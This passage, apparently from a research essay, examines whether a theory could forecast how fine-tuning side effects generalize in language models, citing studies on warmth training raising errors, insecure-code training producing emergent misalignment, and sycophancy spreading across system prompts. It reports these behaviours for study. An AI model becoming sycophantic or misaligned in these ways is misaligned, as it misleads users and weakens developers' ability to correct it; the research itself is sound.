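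Nearness could explain the effect of sadness if the model represents sad messages as closer to the training conversations than other messages. But we couldn't have used it to predict that accuracy would fall instead of rise. The errors on medical exam questions are harder to explain by accidental cues, because those questions presumably look little like everyday chats. However, all the training answers were warm, so the model had no examples showing when warmth was out of place.

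Steering vectors are the most practical way to forecast side effects, because a developer can add a warmth vector and count the model's errors. The closest thing to a test is Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, in which instructing a model to be warm raised errors less than training it to be warm. The theory would apply most directly if the same model had written the training answers under that instruction.

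A developer could design an experiment in which the accounts' predictions differ more sharply. Suppose the training data has warm answers to casually written messages and neutral answers to formal ones, and none of the users is upset. The developer then tests the model on a formal message from someone whose father has just died. If the model has learned to use formality as a cue, it should answer neutrally. If it has become a comforting character, it should respond to the grief despite the formal wording. If nearness determines the response, the model should answer as it was trained to answer whichever kind of message it represents as more similar to the test message, and the developer could measure that similarity beforehand.

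Only influence functions and steering vectors predict the direction of a side effect without relying on someone's judgement. Influence functions have performed poorly in language models. Using steering vectors, Ong and colleagues sometimes got the direction of large side effects wrong, even though they knew the exact vector. A developer forecasting the effects of training doesn't know that vector.

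### Is a theory within reach?

One can reasonably argue that a general theory of fine-tuning generalization is not near, because it would have to account for many factors together. The effect of a dataset depends on what pretraining left in the model, on the training recipe, on chance, and on the other changes that developers make at the same time. But researchers have also found regularities in how fine-tuning generalizes, which make this argument less decisive.

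In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in the same pretraining run and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. In another of their tests, a model had to solve sums despite the distracting pattern of the earlier answers, which were 1, 2 and 3. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on common benchmarks were stable throughout pretraining, so they did not reveal these swings.

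Even two models with the same data and nearly the same pretraining loss can generalize differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles that involved both regions, where accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, including many that failed the harder test.

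If these results were typical, side effects would rarely carry over from one model to another. But they often do, as Ye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found. Mukherjee and colleagues' line between two fields was also nearly the same for models from four families, including one with a different architecture. If p_in is the rate of unsafe advice in the trained field and p_out the rate in another field, then approximately

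Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the two fields but only a little on the model.

There are exceptions. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, β was 0.16 in Olmo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other models. If the rate of unsafe sports advice rose from 50% to 84%, and the rate of unsafe medical advice also started at 50%, the medical rate would rise to 56% in Olmo 3 and to between 65% and 75% in the others. A forecast for Olmo 3 based on the other models would correctly predict an increase but overestimate its size.

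The two sets of findings are compatible. Finished models from different companies learn from much the same web text, including the same stories about villains, so they may end up more alike than copies taken midway through pretraining. Yang and Park's models were also tiny and learned an artificial task.

Differences between models that arise in pretraining can also be partly measured. A simple test of Yang and Park's models before fine-tuning ranked seven of the fifteen best generalizers in the top tenth, compared with the one or two expected by chance. When Yang and Park supplied a model with the cities' true coordinates, its accuracy on the harder questions rose from 17% to 90%. So a theory may need to take a model's representations as an input, but their importance doesn't rule out a theory.

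How a model is trained also matters. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained models on data with misleading patterns, using supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training. No method was best on every task. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that earlier safety training made little difference to emergent misalignment under supervised fine-tuning but reduced it under reinforcement learning. A rule based on results from one method could therefore fail for the other.

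Many smaller training choices matter less. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and length of training changed how much unsafe advice a model learned, but hardly changed how much of it spread for a given amount learned. In one Qwen model, β differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The choice of layers had a larger effect. For medical training and do-it-yourself questions, β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A theory might therefore need to distinguish only a few kinds of recipe, not every possible setting.

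Chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, but not very much. Most of the effects in Ye and colleagues' datasets recurred when they repeated the training. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their models fourteen times each, with the data in a different order every time. Results varied much less between runs of the same model than between models with different pretraining seeds, except in models on the border between poor and good generalization. For those models, a theory could forecast a probability or a range.

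Interactions between interventions may be the hardest problem. A developer who can include or omit each of twenty fixes has over a million possible combinations. When the effects are additive, a few dozen trial runs may be enough, as they were for Siboni and Rostami. But earlier training can change how widely the effects of later training spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer the same way with a playful system prompt as with none, then trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt. The first stage reduced the gap in sycophancy between the playful prompt and others from 26 percentage points to 5.6, because the sycophancy had spread much more widely to the other prompts.

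Murray and colleagues also report an interaction. Removing the whole collection of examples that taught Tülu 3 to push back against users made it deny fewer true facts, even when the researchers varied the invention questions separately. The effects could partly just add up, with each set of examples making denials a little more common. The GPT-4o update is more worrying because each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

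Zhao and colleagues' result also gives some reason to hope that not every interaction has to be discovered by trial and error, because their theory had predicted this one. The first stage moved the playful prompt's activations closer to the default, and the effects of the later training then spread more widely.

These regularities make a theory of how far a known behaviour spreads look achievable. They are much less useful to the developers of the white-lie model, who want to know whether honesty training will weaken its confidentiality before anyone has measured either effect. Mukherjee and colleagues' line relates unsafe advice in one field to unsafe advice in another, and Zhao and colleagues predict where a trained behaviour will appear. In both cases, the researchers already know which behaviour to measure. The persona selection model can suggest behaviours that nobody has measured, but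 its forecasts depend on human judgement. A general theory would have to cover such unmeasured behaviours with a calculation that gives independent forecasters the same answer.
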